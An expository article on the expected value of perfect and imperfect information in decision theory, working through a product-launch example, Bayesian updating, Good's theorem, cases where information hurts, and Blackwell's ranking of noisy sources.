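# The Expected Value of Imperfect Information: How Much a Noisy Answer Can Reduce Expected Loss

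## What is it worth to know more before deciding?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much getting an answer before making a choice improves the expected result of that choice. The answer may come from a laboratory test, a market survey or a consultant. Most such sources are sometimes wrong, and the expected value of imperfect information (EVII) measures what an answer from a fallible source is worth. Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information (EVSI) when the answer consists of data from a study. Neither can exceed the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the value of an answer that settles the matter for certain. EVPI is the easiest of the three to calculate because it depends only on the decision and the decider's probabilities.

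### A launch decision and its expected loss

A company must decide whether to launch a product, which will either succeed or fail. Decision theorists call these two possibilities states. Exactly one state holds, but the company does not know which. Its options, launching and not launching, are called acts, and each act has a payoff in each state. Launching gains 100 (say, in thousands of dollars) if the product succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. Not launching pays 0 either way. Before learning anything more, the company gives success a probability of 0.4 and failure a probability of 0.6. These probabilities are its prior.

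The expected payoff of an act is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Launching has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, and not launching has a payoff of 0, so the company launches, even though the launch has a 60% chance of losing money.

Because the company doesn't know the state, it may choose an act that isn't the best one for that state. An act's loss in each state is how far it falls short of the best act there, and its expected loss is the average of these losses over the states.

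| Act | Loss if the product succeeds (0.4) | Loss if it fails (0.6) | Expected loss | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | 0 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Do not launch | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The 100 in the bottom row is money the company never earns, which counts as a loss here just as much as money it pays out.

Now suppose the company could ask a clairvoyant, an idea Ronald Howard introduced in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). The company launches and gains 100 if the clairvoyant foresees success, and stays out and gets 0 if the clairvoyant foresees failure. Howard points out that until the clairvoyant answers, the decision maker can only weight the possible answers by their prior probabilities. The expected payoff with clairvoyance is therefore 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0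 = 40. Without it, the expected payoff was 10, so the EVPI is 30.

That is also the expected loss of launching, and the two numbers always agree. Write V(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s. The loss of a in s is the largest payoff available in s minus V(a, s), and averaging over the states gives

expected loss of a = E[max V(·, s)] − E[V(a, s)].

The first term on the right is the expected payoff with a clairvoyant (40 here), which is the same for every act. So the act with the highest expected payoff also has the lowest expected loss, and that loss equals the expected payoff the clairvoyant would add. It is also the most that a risk-neutral decider, one who cares only about the average amount of money, would pay for clairvoyance. A company that pays b for clairvoyance averages 40 − b instead of 10, so it breaks even at b = 30.

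Maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected regret are the same rule if the chosen act does not change the probabilities of the states. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a summer-school lecture from a society that studies imprecise probabilities, makes this independence a premise of the result. Without it, the two rules can disagree. Suppose the company could add an advertising campaign that costs 20 and raises the chance of success to 0.7. The campaign has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 70 = 35, compared with 10 for a plain launch. But its expected loss is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35, which is worse than the plain launch's 30. The loss table includes the campaign's cost in the success state but not the benefit of making that state more likely. In the original launch decision, the company's choice does not affect whether the product is good,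 so the two rules agree.

The value of 30 comes entirely from news of failure. If the company learns that the launch will succeed, it goes ahead, as it would have done anyway. If it learns that the launch will fail, which happens with probability 0.6, it cancels and saves 50, so the expected saving is 30. Gross's *Value of Information*, a set of engineering lectures from the University of Illinois, makes the same point about an investor who holds a high-risk stock. An infallible expert who predicts a rising market adds nothing, since the investor would keep the stock anyway. The expert helps only by predicting a flat or falling market, which leads the investor to move the money to a savings account. The expected return is 580 without the expert and 1,000 with, so the investor should pay at most 420 for the prediction.

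Whatever its source, a free answer never has an expected value below zero, because the decider can ignore it. Nor can an answer about the states be worth more than certainty about them. If a research firm wants 35 for a study of the launch, the company can refuse without asking how reliable the study would be, because even certainty would be worth less than that. Howard compared clairvoyance to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that nobody can build but that engineers use as a standard for judging real ones.

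Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) linked loss and information a few years before Howard's paper. They wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* for business administrators who had to decide how much sampling to pay for. The second part of the book opens with a chapter titled "Additive Utility, Opportunity Loss, and the Value of Information". Opportunity loss is the older name for the shortfall in the table above. Howard added the clairvoyant and a criticism of information theory, which is discussed below.

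### Why a cautious decider may pay a different price

In a 1967 sequel, also in the collection, Howard remarked that few decision-makers would be content to judge ventures by their expected returns alone, as a risk-neutral person does. Economists represent caution with a utility function, a curve that turns amounts of money into degrees of preference. A straight line represents risk neutrality, and a curve that flattens as money increases represents risk aversion. A risk-averse person values a gamble at less than its average payoff. The sure sum that the person would accept in place of the gamble is its certainty equivalent.

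With a curved utility function, the buying price of information needs its own definition. Abbas and Hazen, in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, define it as the payment that gives the decider the same expected utility with the information as without it. Finding it generally means solving an equation by trial, because the payment must be subtracted from every payoff before the utility function is applied. They prove that the buying price is guaranteed to equal the gain in certainty equivalent only when utility is linear or exponential. With other utility functions, paying for the information makes the decider slightly poorer, which changes their attitude to the remaining gamble.

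Exponential utility is simple enough to work out for the launch. Let the utility of a payoff x be 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where ρ is the company's risk tolerance. A smaller ρ means a more cautious company.

| Risk tolerance ρ | Best act without the clairvoyant | Buying price of clairvoyance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited (risk-neutral) | Launch | 30 |
| 200 | Do not launch | 34.2 |
| 100 | Do not launch | 29.1 |
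| 50 | Do not launch | 21.2 |

As the company becomes more cautious, the price it would pay the clairvoyant first rises and then falls. A mildly cautious company will not launch uninformed, so the clairvoyant gives it a safe chance at a gain of 100 that it would otherwise forgo. As caution grows further, an uncertain 100 is worth less to the company, and the price falls. This fits a general result from Hilton (1981), which Abbas and Hazen cite, that there is no fixed relation between how risk-averse a decider is and how much information is worth.

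Abbas and Hazen argue against measuring information by the rise in expected utility instead of by its price. Their example has two departments of one organization that share an exponential utility function. One department can take nothing or an even gamble on winning or losing $1,000. The other can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble that wins $2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 otherwise. At a risk tolerance of $3,000, knowing the outcome of the even gamble is worth about $460 and knowing the outcome of the other gamble about $620. Yet the even gamble shows the larger rise in expected utility, so a headquarters that ranked the two inquiries by utility would put the less valuable one first. For a risk-neutral decider the two measures agree, and the reduction in expected loss can be read directly as money.

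### From an answer to new probabilities

A clairvoyant's answer moves the probability of one state to 1 and of all the others to 0. A fallible source moves them less far, and Bayes' rule gives the distance. For a state s and an answer r,

P(s given r) = P(r given s) × P(s) / P(r).

The result is the posterior, the probability of the state after the answer arrives. P(r) is the overall chance of receiving that answer, found by summing P(r given s) × P(s) over all the states.

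Gross applies the rule to an economist who forecasts the stock market. The investor's prior is 0.5 for a rising market, 0.3 for a flat one and 0.2 for a falling one. In the past, the economist forecast "up" in 80% of the periods when the market rose, 15% of those when it stayed flat and 20% of those when it fell. The overall probability of an "up" forecast is therefore 0.40 + 0.045 + 0.04 = 0.485, and the posterior probability of a rise after that forecast is 0.40 / 0.485, or about 0.82. This posterior depends on the prior as well as the economist's record, so the 80% figure is not the probability that an "up" forecast is right. If the prior for a rise were 0.1, a rise would still be less likely than not after an "up" forecast.

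The average of the posterior probabilities over all possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the prior. So an investor cannot expect to become more optimistic by consulting the economist. The investor benefits because different answers lead to different probabilities, and the investor can act differently on each.

### Bits are not a price

There is another established way to measure what an answer brings, which makes no mention of payoffs. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured uncertainty by entropy:

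H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where the sum runs over the states. The unit is the bit. Entropy is, roughly, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which state holds, provided that the questioner chooses them well and can settle many cases together. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin known to have landed heads has an entropy of 0.

Suppose someone sees the coin and reports the result, correctly 90% of the time whichever way it fell. After a report of "heads", Bayes' rule puts the probability of heads at 0.9. The remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and it is the same after a report of "tails". On average, the report lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47. This expected reduction, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the report and the coin, and is just over half the 1 bit that an error-free report would provide.

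The value of the report depends on the decision at hand, so it can't be determined from the 0.53 bits alone. Someone who must call the coin, winning 100 if right and losing 100 if wrong, gains 80 on average from hearing the report. But the report is worth nothing to someone offered a bet that pays 100 on heads and costs 1 on tails, because they should take the bet even if the chance of heads is only 10%. The only firm connection between mutual information and value is that a report with zero mutual information leaves every probability at its prior value and so cannot improve any decision.

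In the launch decision too, perfect information can be worth less when entropy is higher. The EVPI peaks at 33.3 when the prior probability of success is 1/3, the point at which launching and staying out are equally attractive. Raising that probability to 1/2 makes success and failure equally likely, which increases the entropy from 0.92 bits to its maximum of 1 but lowers the EVPI to 25.

Howard objected that, by Shannon's measure, losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. He argued that attempts to use the measure outside communications had mostly failed, and had been bound to, because a theory that leaves out consequences cannot express how much an uncertainty matters to the person deciding.

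In the paper's main example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The best uninformed bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing the cost exactly before bidding raises this by only 1/96. Knowing the rival bid raises it by 27/96, because the company can then bid just under its rival whenever the contract looks worth having. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, even though specifying either to the nearest thousandth takes a similar number of bits, about 10 for the cost and 11 for the rival bid.

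Howard found that knowing both the cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, even though the two are independent and their entropies add exactly. Knowing the cost is worth 1/96 by itself but 2/96 to a company that already knows the rival bid, because the company can then tell whether a bid just under its rival's would cover the cost.

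## How is the value of an unreliable answer calculated?

The company in the launch decision could commission a market test that reports either "good" or "bad". Suppose the test reports "good" for 80% of the products that would succeed and "bad" for 80% of those that would fail. The company can calculate what the test is worth before ordering it by deciding what it would do after each report.

1. List the possible answers. Here they are "good" and "bad".
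2. Find the probability of each answer. The test reports "good" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and "bad" with probability 0.56.
3. Update the prior on each answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of success is 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73 after "good" and 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14 after "bad".
4. Choose the best act for each posterior. After "good", launching has an expected payoff of about 59.1, so the company launches. After "bad", launching would average about −28.6, so the company stays out and gets 0.
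5. Average over the answers: 0.44 × 59.1 + 0.56 × 0 = 26.
6. Subtract the value of deciding now, which is 10. The EVII is 16.

In symbols, with r for an answer,

EVII = Σ_r P(r) max_a Σ_s P(s given r) V(a, s) − max_a Σ_s P(s) V(a, s).

The calculation works equally well in losses. If L(a, s) is the loss of act a in state s, then

EVII = min_a Σ_s P(s) L(a, s) − Σ_r P(r) min_a Σ_s P(s given r) L(a, s).

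The first term, the expected loss of deciding now, is 30. After a "good" result, the company launches, with an expected loss of about 13.6. After a "bad" result, it stays out, with an expected loss of about 14.3, because it may be missing a success. These losses average 14, so the test reduces the expected loss by 16.

Raiffa and Schlaifer called this preposterior analysis because the company does it before it has a posterior. After the report arrives, the company only has to choose the best act for one posterior, which they called terminal analysis. They also described a second route, the normal form, which compares complete strategies. The company has four: always launch, never launch, follow the test, or do the opposite. Their expected payoffs are 10, 0, 26 and −16, so the best again beats deciding now by 16. Raiffa and Schlaifer proved that the two routes always lead to the same course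 of action, but they preferred the first. With ten possible answers and two acts, the normal form has 1,024 strategies to compare, while the first route has only ten posteriors to consider.

### How reliable does the test have to be?

Let q be the probability that the test is right, in either state. Following the test has an expected payoff of 0.4q × 100 − 0.6(1 − q) × 50 = 70q − 30. Deciding now has an expected payoff of 10, so following the test adds 70q − 40, which is 16 at q = 0.8 and 30 at q = 1. The gain is zero at q = 4/7, or about 0.57.

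A test with q between 1/2 and 4/7 provides some information, but it is worth nothing because it can't change what the company does. Launching is the better act whenever the probability of success is above 1/3. If q is 0.55, a "bad" report lowers that probability from 0.40 to about 0.35, so the company still launches.

A test that is wrong more often than right can still be valuable if the company knows this and treats each report as its opposite. At q = 0 the test is always wrong, so it is worth the full 30. The test is worthless when q is from 3/7 to 4/7.

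This flat stretch exists because the company has only two acts to choose from. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note from the 1920s, Ramsey (1990) considered a decider who can adjust an act smoothly, so that the best setting changes whenever the probability does. Ramsey showed that the gain from any relevant answer is then positive.

The cutoff of 4/7 depends on the payoffs and the prior, so it would be different for another decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians treated the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" while considering the consequences in name only. The same complaint would apply to a fixed standard of reliability for every test.

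### Which mistakes does the test make?

Most real tests are better at detecting one state than the other. Let d be the share of successes that the test detects and f the share of failures. If the company follows the test, it avoids a loss of 50 on each failure it detects and forgoes 100 on each success it misses. The value of following the test is therefore

0.6 × 50 × f − 0.4 × 100 × (1 − d) = 30f − 40(1 − d).

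When this is negative, the company does better to ignore the test and launch.

| Successes detected | Failures detected | Chance that the report is right | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 65% | 77% | 17.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 16 |
| 65% | 95% | 83% | 14.5 |

The test that is right most often is worth the least. It is right most often because it is good at spotting failures, which are more common than successes. But missing a success causes twice the loss of missing a failure, which more than offsets the difference in frequency.

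Distinguishing between two answers adds no value if both lead to the same decision. Gross's economist can forecast "up", "flat" or "down", but the investor keeps the high-risk stock only after "up", when its expected return is 1,164. After "flat" or "down", the investor moves to the savings account, which returns 500. The average is 0.485 × 1,164 + 0.515 × 500 ≈ 822, so the forecast is worth 822 − 580 = 242, a little over half the value of an infallible one. The forecast would still be worth 242 if the economist said only "up" or "not up", with the same record.

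When the answer is data from a study, the calculation is the same but there are more possible answers. Suppose the company interviews ten potential customers. Each says "yes" with probability 0.6 if the product will succeed and 0.4 if it will fail, independently of the others. The answer is the number of yeses, from 0 to 10. Five yeses leave the probability of success at the prior value of 0.4, and four bring it below 1/3, so the company should launch if it gets five or more. This rule detects about 83% of successes and 63% of failures. By the formula above, the ten interviews have an EVSI of about 12.3, compared with 2 for a single interview.

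In many studies the unknown state is a quantity, such as the share of all customers who would buy, and there are too many possible results to list. Raiffa and Schlaifer simplified such problems by choosing a prior from a family of curves that also contains the posterior, whatever the data. The data then change only a few parameters of the curve, and the analyst averages over the values those parameters might take. Where no such family fits, analysts usually simulate the study many times.

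### Good's theorem

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof that a free answer never has a negative value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given who its jockey is, and another given everything a bettor knows about the race. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good replied that acting on more evidence has an expected utility at least as high as acting on less.

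To follow the proof, split each act's expected payoff according to the answer that the source would give. Write

W(a, r) = Σ_s P(s) P(r given s) V(a, s)

for the part of act a's expected payoff that comes from cases in which the answer is r. For the launch with an 80% test, the parts are as follows.

| Act | Test reports "good" | Test reports "bad" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | 26 | −16 | 10 |
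| Do not launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act in each column | 26 | 0 | 26 |

A company that decides now has to choose one row and accept its total. A company that waits for the test can choose the better entry in each column. The largest entry in a column is at least as large as the entry in any particular row, so

Σ_r max_a W(a, r) ≥ max_a Σ_r W(a, r).

The left side is the expected payoff with the answer and the right side is the expected payoff without it, so the EVII can't be negative. The EVII also can't exceed the EVPI, because under the loss formula it equals the EVPI minus the average loss that remains after the answer, and no loss is below zero.

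The two sides are equal if the same act is best, or tied for best, after every answer. Torsell's version of this condition is slightly too strong because it requires the whole set of best acts to be the same after every answer. At q = 4/7, for example, launching is the only best act after "good" but ties with staying out after "bad", so the sets differ even though the test is worth nothing.

Torsell lists Ramsey, L. J. Savage, and Raiffa and Schlaifer as Good's forerunners, and adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

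The theorem is about expectations, so a tip may still mislead the person who listens to it, as Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now*. With the 80% test, the company has a 0.48 probability of avoiding a failure and saving 50, and a 0.08 probability of abandoning a success and giving up 100. Otherwise it launches, as it would have without the test. The average gain from the test is 24 − 8 = 16.

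The result also holds when the answer is unclear. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends it to evidence that is itself uncertain, such as a glimpse in poor light that makes something more probable without establishing it. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* shows that the result requires little more than the decider's confidence that the coming change of belief is genuine learning. The average of the possible posteriors then equals the prior, and the inequality follows.

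### When a free answer does harm

Savage thought it almost obvious that information could not hurt, because a person is "free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). In several of the known exceptions, the decision-maker either cannot ignore the information or could but does not.

Good's proof assumes that asking costs nothing and does not change the acts being chosen between. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, with the option of first learning the villain's identity. Learning it would spoil the novel, and the reader could not then go back to not knowing. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry.

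The proof also leaves out other people's reactions. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their combined output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader produces 60, the follower's best reply is 30, and the follower earns only 900. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of duopoly as an example of information with a negative value. The follower would like to ignore what it sees and produce 40, but the leader has no reason to believe that it will. If the follower could look in secret, it would lose nothing, because the leader would still produce 40.

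The same thing can happen when the information is about the state of the world. Wheeler presents a game by the economist Martin Osborne with two equally likely states. Player 2 chooses between a safe option and two risky ones, each of which suits one of the states. If Player 1 cooperates, the safe option gives Player 2 a payoff of 2 in either state, the right risky option gives 3 and the wrong one gives 0. An uninformed Player 2 chooses the safe option, because guessing between the risky ones averages only 1.5. Player 1 then does best to cooperate, and both get 2. But if Player 1 knows that Player 2 has learned the state, Player 1 expects Player 2 to choose the right risky option, which would leave Player 1 with nothing for cooperating. Player 1 therefore stops cooperating, and Player 2 gets at most 1.5.

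Wheeler argues that information can hurt a person deciding alone, whereas Osborne held that it could hurt only in games. Wheeler's argument concerns deciders whose uncertainty is a range of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose someone puts the chance that Germany will win the next World Cup anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and can pay 40 for a ticket that returns 100 if a fair coin lands heads. The ticket has an expected gain of 10. Before deciding, this person may learn whether the coin and the football "match", which means heads and a German win or tails and no German win. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability of a German win, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If they don't match, it becomes the probability that Germany doesn't win, which has the same range. Someone who judges a bet by the worst probability in the range would buy the ticket without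 asking but refuse it after either answer, and so loses the expected gain of 10 by asking. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* likewise argues that such deciders are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. Good's theorem still holds, because it assumes a decider who has a single probability for each state and maximizes expected utility.

It also assumes that the decider's choice is not evidence about the state. In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes someone would pick without evidence and put $1 in that box. A friend who saw this offers a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. The chooser is sure of $1 without reading the note, but expects $0.90 after reading and following it. The standard calculation would value the uninformed choice at only $0.50, because it treats the contents of the boxes as independent of the choice.

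Ahmed and Salow question whether people always know what they have learned. In their example, a clock has no markings and its hand can be in any of 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can narrow the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer gives "even" a probability of 2/3 and pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is even. The bet loses, and a similar bet on "odd" would lose if the position were even. Anyone who foresaw this would refuse to look. The example assumes that the viewer gives the three positions equal weight, since a viewer who gave the middle one a probability of 0.8 would bet correctly. It also assumes that the viewer can't tell which three positions remain, since the middle one is always the true position and knowing the three would reveal it. Philosophers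 disagree about whether perception works like this, but Good's proof assumes that such cases don't arise.

### What if the decider misjudges the source?

Good's proof assumes that deciders will update correctly, and Skyrms notes that they must also be certain that they will. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that there are good reasons to doubt this, and that an agent with such doubts can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information.

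A common way to update wrongly is to misjudge the source's reliability. Suppose the company believes that its test is right 80% of the time, but the test is no better than a coin toss. The company follows the test, so it launches half the time at random and averages 5 instead of 10. It expected to gain 16 from the test but loses 5, plus whatever it paid for the test. In general, a company that follows the test gains 70q − 40, where q is the true reliability, so it loses whenever q is below 4/7.

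Underrating the test is less dangerous. A company that thinks an 80% test is only 55% reliable ignores it and forgoes 16, but is no worse off than it would be without the test. Some errors don't affect the decision. A company that believes q is 0.95 when it is really 0.7 follows the test, as it should, and gains 9. Its mistake matters only if it pays more than 9 for the test, which it may well do because it thinks the test is worth 26.5.

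Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, describes the same asymmetry for decision-makers in general. Someone who underreacts, ending up between the prior and the correct posterior, never does worse on average with information than without it, a result Whitmeyer credits to Morris and Shin and to Braghieri. The possible harm from overreacting has no limit. In Whitmeyer's example, an act pays 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, the two states are equally likely, and doing nothing pays 0. The act is worth taking only if the probability of the good state is above 0.6. The most favorable signal raises that probability to 0.5625, so someone who updates correctly does nothing and the signal has no value. Someone who overreacts to the same signal and raises the probability to 0.625 takes the act and loses about 1.7 on average.

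Underreaction can still make a more informative source worth less than a less informative one. Whitmeyer considers someone who moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. One source leads to a correct posterior of either 0 or 0.75. A second, more informative source splits the 0.75 into 0.625 and 0.875. Someone who updates correctly gains 5 from either source. The underreactor also gains 5 from the first source. With the second, they treat the posterior of 0.625 as 0.5625, fail to act on it, and gain only about 4.6.

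## When is one unreliable source better than another for every decision?

Whitmeyer could call one source more informative than another without mentioning a decision, because anyone with the more informative source can treat two of its answers as one and so imitate the other source. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used this kind of imitation to compare sources in general. According to Blackwell's theorem, source P is worth at least as much as source Q to every decision-maker, whatever their prior and payoffs, exactly when someone could produce Q by adding noise to P.

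### Adding noise to an answer

Suppose a careless clerk relays the results of the 80% test to the company, passing on every "good" report but changing half of the "bad" ones to "good" at random. The clerk doesn't know whether the product will succeed, so the changes depend only on the report, which makes this an example of what statisticians call garbling.

A table of probabilities can describe the test, with a row for each state (success, then failure) and a column for each answer ("good", then "bad"). A similar table describes the clerk, with a row for each report received and a column for each report passed on. Multiplying the two as matrices gives the source that the company actually hears:

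```
     test P             clerk M           result Q
  [ 0.8  0.2 ]   ×   [ 1.0  0.0 ]   =   [ 0.9  0.1 ]
  [ 0.2  0.8 ]       [ 0.5  0.5 ]       [ 0.6  0.4 ]
```

For a product that will succeed, the test reports "good" with probability 0.8 and the clerk adds half of the remaining 0.2, for a total of 0.9. In general, Q is a garbling of P if PM = Q for some matrix M with no negative entries and rows that each sum to 1.

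The garbled test identifies 90% of successes, up from 80% for the original test. But it identifies only 40% of failures, and its value in the launch decision falls from 16 to 8.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* garbles, or adds random noise to, a source with three answers. Applied to the launch, a successful product gets "good", "unclear" or "bad" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a failing one gets them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Tossing a coin to turn each "unclear" into "good" or "bad" produces a test that is right 75% of the time. This test is worth 12.5 to the company, compared with 14 for the three-answer source, because the coin makes the company cancel some launches it should have gone ahead with.

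Nobody can reverse this garbling. If success and failure start equally likely, a "good" from the three-answer source raises the probability of success to 0.86. A "good" from the 75% test raises it only to 0.75, and further processing of the test's answer cannot raise it higher.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction is easy. Suppose Q is a garbling of P, and take the best plan for someone who has Q, which assigns an act a_k to each answer k. A person who has P can receive an answer j, draw an answer k at random with the probabilities in row j of M, and then do a_k. In every state s, this gives the same expected payoff as having Q:

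Σ_j P(j given s) Σ_k M(k given j) V(a_k, s) = Σ_k Q(k given s) V(a_k, s).

So P is worth at least as much as Q, and usually more, since the person can drop the random draw and choose the best act for each answer j. This argument doesn't depend on the prior or the payoffs, so it holds for every decision.

The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if P is worth at least as much as Q in every decision, a single garbling turns P into Q. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves this by treating the problem as a game, following a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick. A challenger chooses a decision by specifying, for each answer Q can give, an act with a loss between 0 and 1 in each state. An imitator chooses a garbling of P. The imitator then pays the challenger the expected loss from acting on the garbled P minus the expected loss from acting on Q, summed over the states.

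An imitator who knew the challenger's choice could always avoid paying. P is at least as good as Q in that decision, so some rule for picking among the challenger's acts based on P does no worse than Q, and any such rule is a garbling. The imitator might need a different garbling for each decision. But the game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium, so the imitator can use a single garbling M₀ to avoid paying whatever the challenger chooses.

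Suppose that in some state PM₀ produced some answer more often than Q does. The challenger could assign a loss of 1 to that answer in that state and 0 to everything else, and the imitator would have to pay. So PM₀ never produces any answer more often than Q does in any state. Since the probabilities in each row sum to 1 in both tables, the tables must be identical.

*Complementary Information Sources* (2026) gives a shorter, geometric argument. The garblings of P form a convex set, so if Q is not one of them, a flat surface separates Q from the set. The coefficients of that surface can serve as the payoffs of a decision in which Q is worth more than P.

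In 1951 Blackwell proved the easy direction in general but the converse only for two states, and he did not know whether it held for more. Sherman and Stein soon extended the converse to any finite number of states and answers. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that also covers sources with infinitely many possible answers.

### When neither test is better

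The previous section compared a test that detects 95% of successes and 65% of failures (test S) with one that detects 65% of successes and 95% of failures (test F). In the launch decision, S is worth 17.5 and F is worth 14.5.

Suppose a success would pay 60 instead of 100. Launching without a test now has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 50 = −6, so the company launches only after a favorable result. Following S gives an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.95 × 60 − 0.6 × 0.35 × 50 = 12.3. Following F gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 60 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 50 = 14.1, so F is now worth more. More extreme payoffs make one test or the other worthless.

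| Payoff of a success | Probability of success needed to justify launching | Value of S | Value of F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.09 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.1 |

By the easy direction of the theorem, neither test can be a garbling of the other. F wrongly reports "good" for only 5% of failures, while S does so for 35%. To match F's 5% rate, someone using S would have to discard six out of every seven "good" reports, and would then detect only about 14% of successes, far short of F's 65%. Someone using F to imitate S has the same problem in reverse.

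Blackwell showed that, for tests with two answers and two states, one test is better than another for every decision if its lowest posterior is at least as low and its highest posterior is at least as high. In the launch decision, S moves the probability of success to either 0.05 or 0.64, and F moves it to either 0.20 or 0.90. S gives stronger evidence of failure, but F gives stronger evidence of success, so which test is worth more depends on the break-even probability. S is worth more if that probability is between 0.05 and 0.4, where launching is the default, and F is worth more if it is between 0.4 and 0.90.

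With three states, even a good source may not beat a nearly useless one for every decision. Suppose demand for the product will be low, medium or high, with equal probability. A good survey reports "strong" with probability 0 if demand is low, 1/2 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. For a feeble survey, these probabilities are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. The good survey rules out either low or high demand, but it leaves the probability of medium demand at 1/3 whatever it reports. The feeble survey shifts that probability to about 0.331 or 0.336. So someone considering a bet on medium demand that breaks even at 1/3 gains a tiny amount from the feeble survey and nothing from the good one. Blackwell used an example of this kind to show that, with more than two states, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can destroy the ranking.

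The ranking does settle some practical questions. In another of Blackwell's examples, a researcher knows how common two characteristics are in a population, say a disease at 5% and a genetic variant at 30%, and wants to know whether the two are independent or occur together at some other specified rate. The researcher can draw each person in the sample from those with the disease, those without it, those with the variant or those without it. Sampling from the rarest of these four groups is best whatever the researcher intends to do with the result. If P beats Q, then P together with an independent third source also beats Q together with that source.

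Recent papers have tried to rank more pairs of sources, or to keep the ranking for other kinds of decider. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) relaxes the conditions on the garbling matrix to get an order that can rank some pairs that Blackwell's cannot. By Blackwell's theorem, though, the lower-ranked source in each of these extra pairs is still worth more for some decision with some prior. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) considers deciders who know their prior only in part and guard against the worst case. Wheeler's football bet showed that deciders of this general type can lose by asking, but in this paper's setting a source is still worth at least as much as any garbling of it.

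Someone who cares about only some decisions could also compare sources on those alone. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) works out when such a restricted ranking can still be described in terms of noise. Each decision has a curve showing the best expected payoff for each set of probabilities the decider might hold. For any two curves in the collection, the collection must also include the curve that takes the higher of their values at each point. In effect, if the collection covers two decisions, it must also cover the decision of someone who hears the answer and then picks which of the two to face.

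### Why no single score can rank sources

Any numerical score must rank S above F, F above S, or the two as equal. Each ranking is wrong in the original launch decision, the version where success pays 60, or both. For example, with the company's prior, the mutual information between the test and the outcome is 0.30 bits for S and 0.32 for F, so a company that bought the test with more mutual information would choose F and give up 3 in the original decision.

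The ranking by mutual information can also change with the prior. If the prior probability of success were 0.6 instead of 0.4, S would provide 0.32 bits and F 0.30. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, therefore counts a source as more informative, on a given measure of uncertainty, only if it leaves no more expected uncertainty than the other source at every prior. This ranking is again partial in general.

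Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, argues that the information in an experiment has too many dimensions for one number to capture. Ginebra requires only that a measure of information be a real number, equal zero for pure noise, and never be lower for a source than for a garbling of that source. Mutual information meets these requirements, as do many other measures, including the value of a source in any one fixed decision. These measures agree whenever Blackwell's theorem ranks two sources, but may disagree about any other pair.

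### What entropy does measure

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) proposed using mutual information to measure how much information an experiment provides. He contrasted this measure with Blackwell's method and intended it for experiments meant "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". This partly answers Howard's complaint that entropy leaves out consequences, since a scientist may not yet know what they will be.

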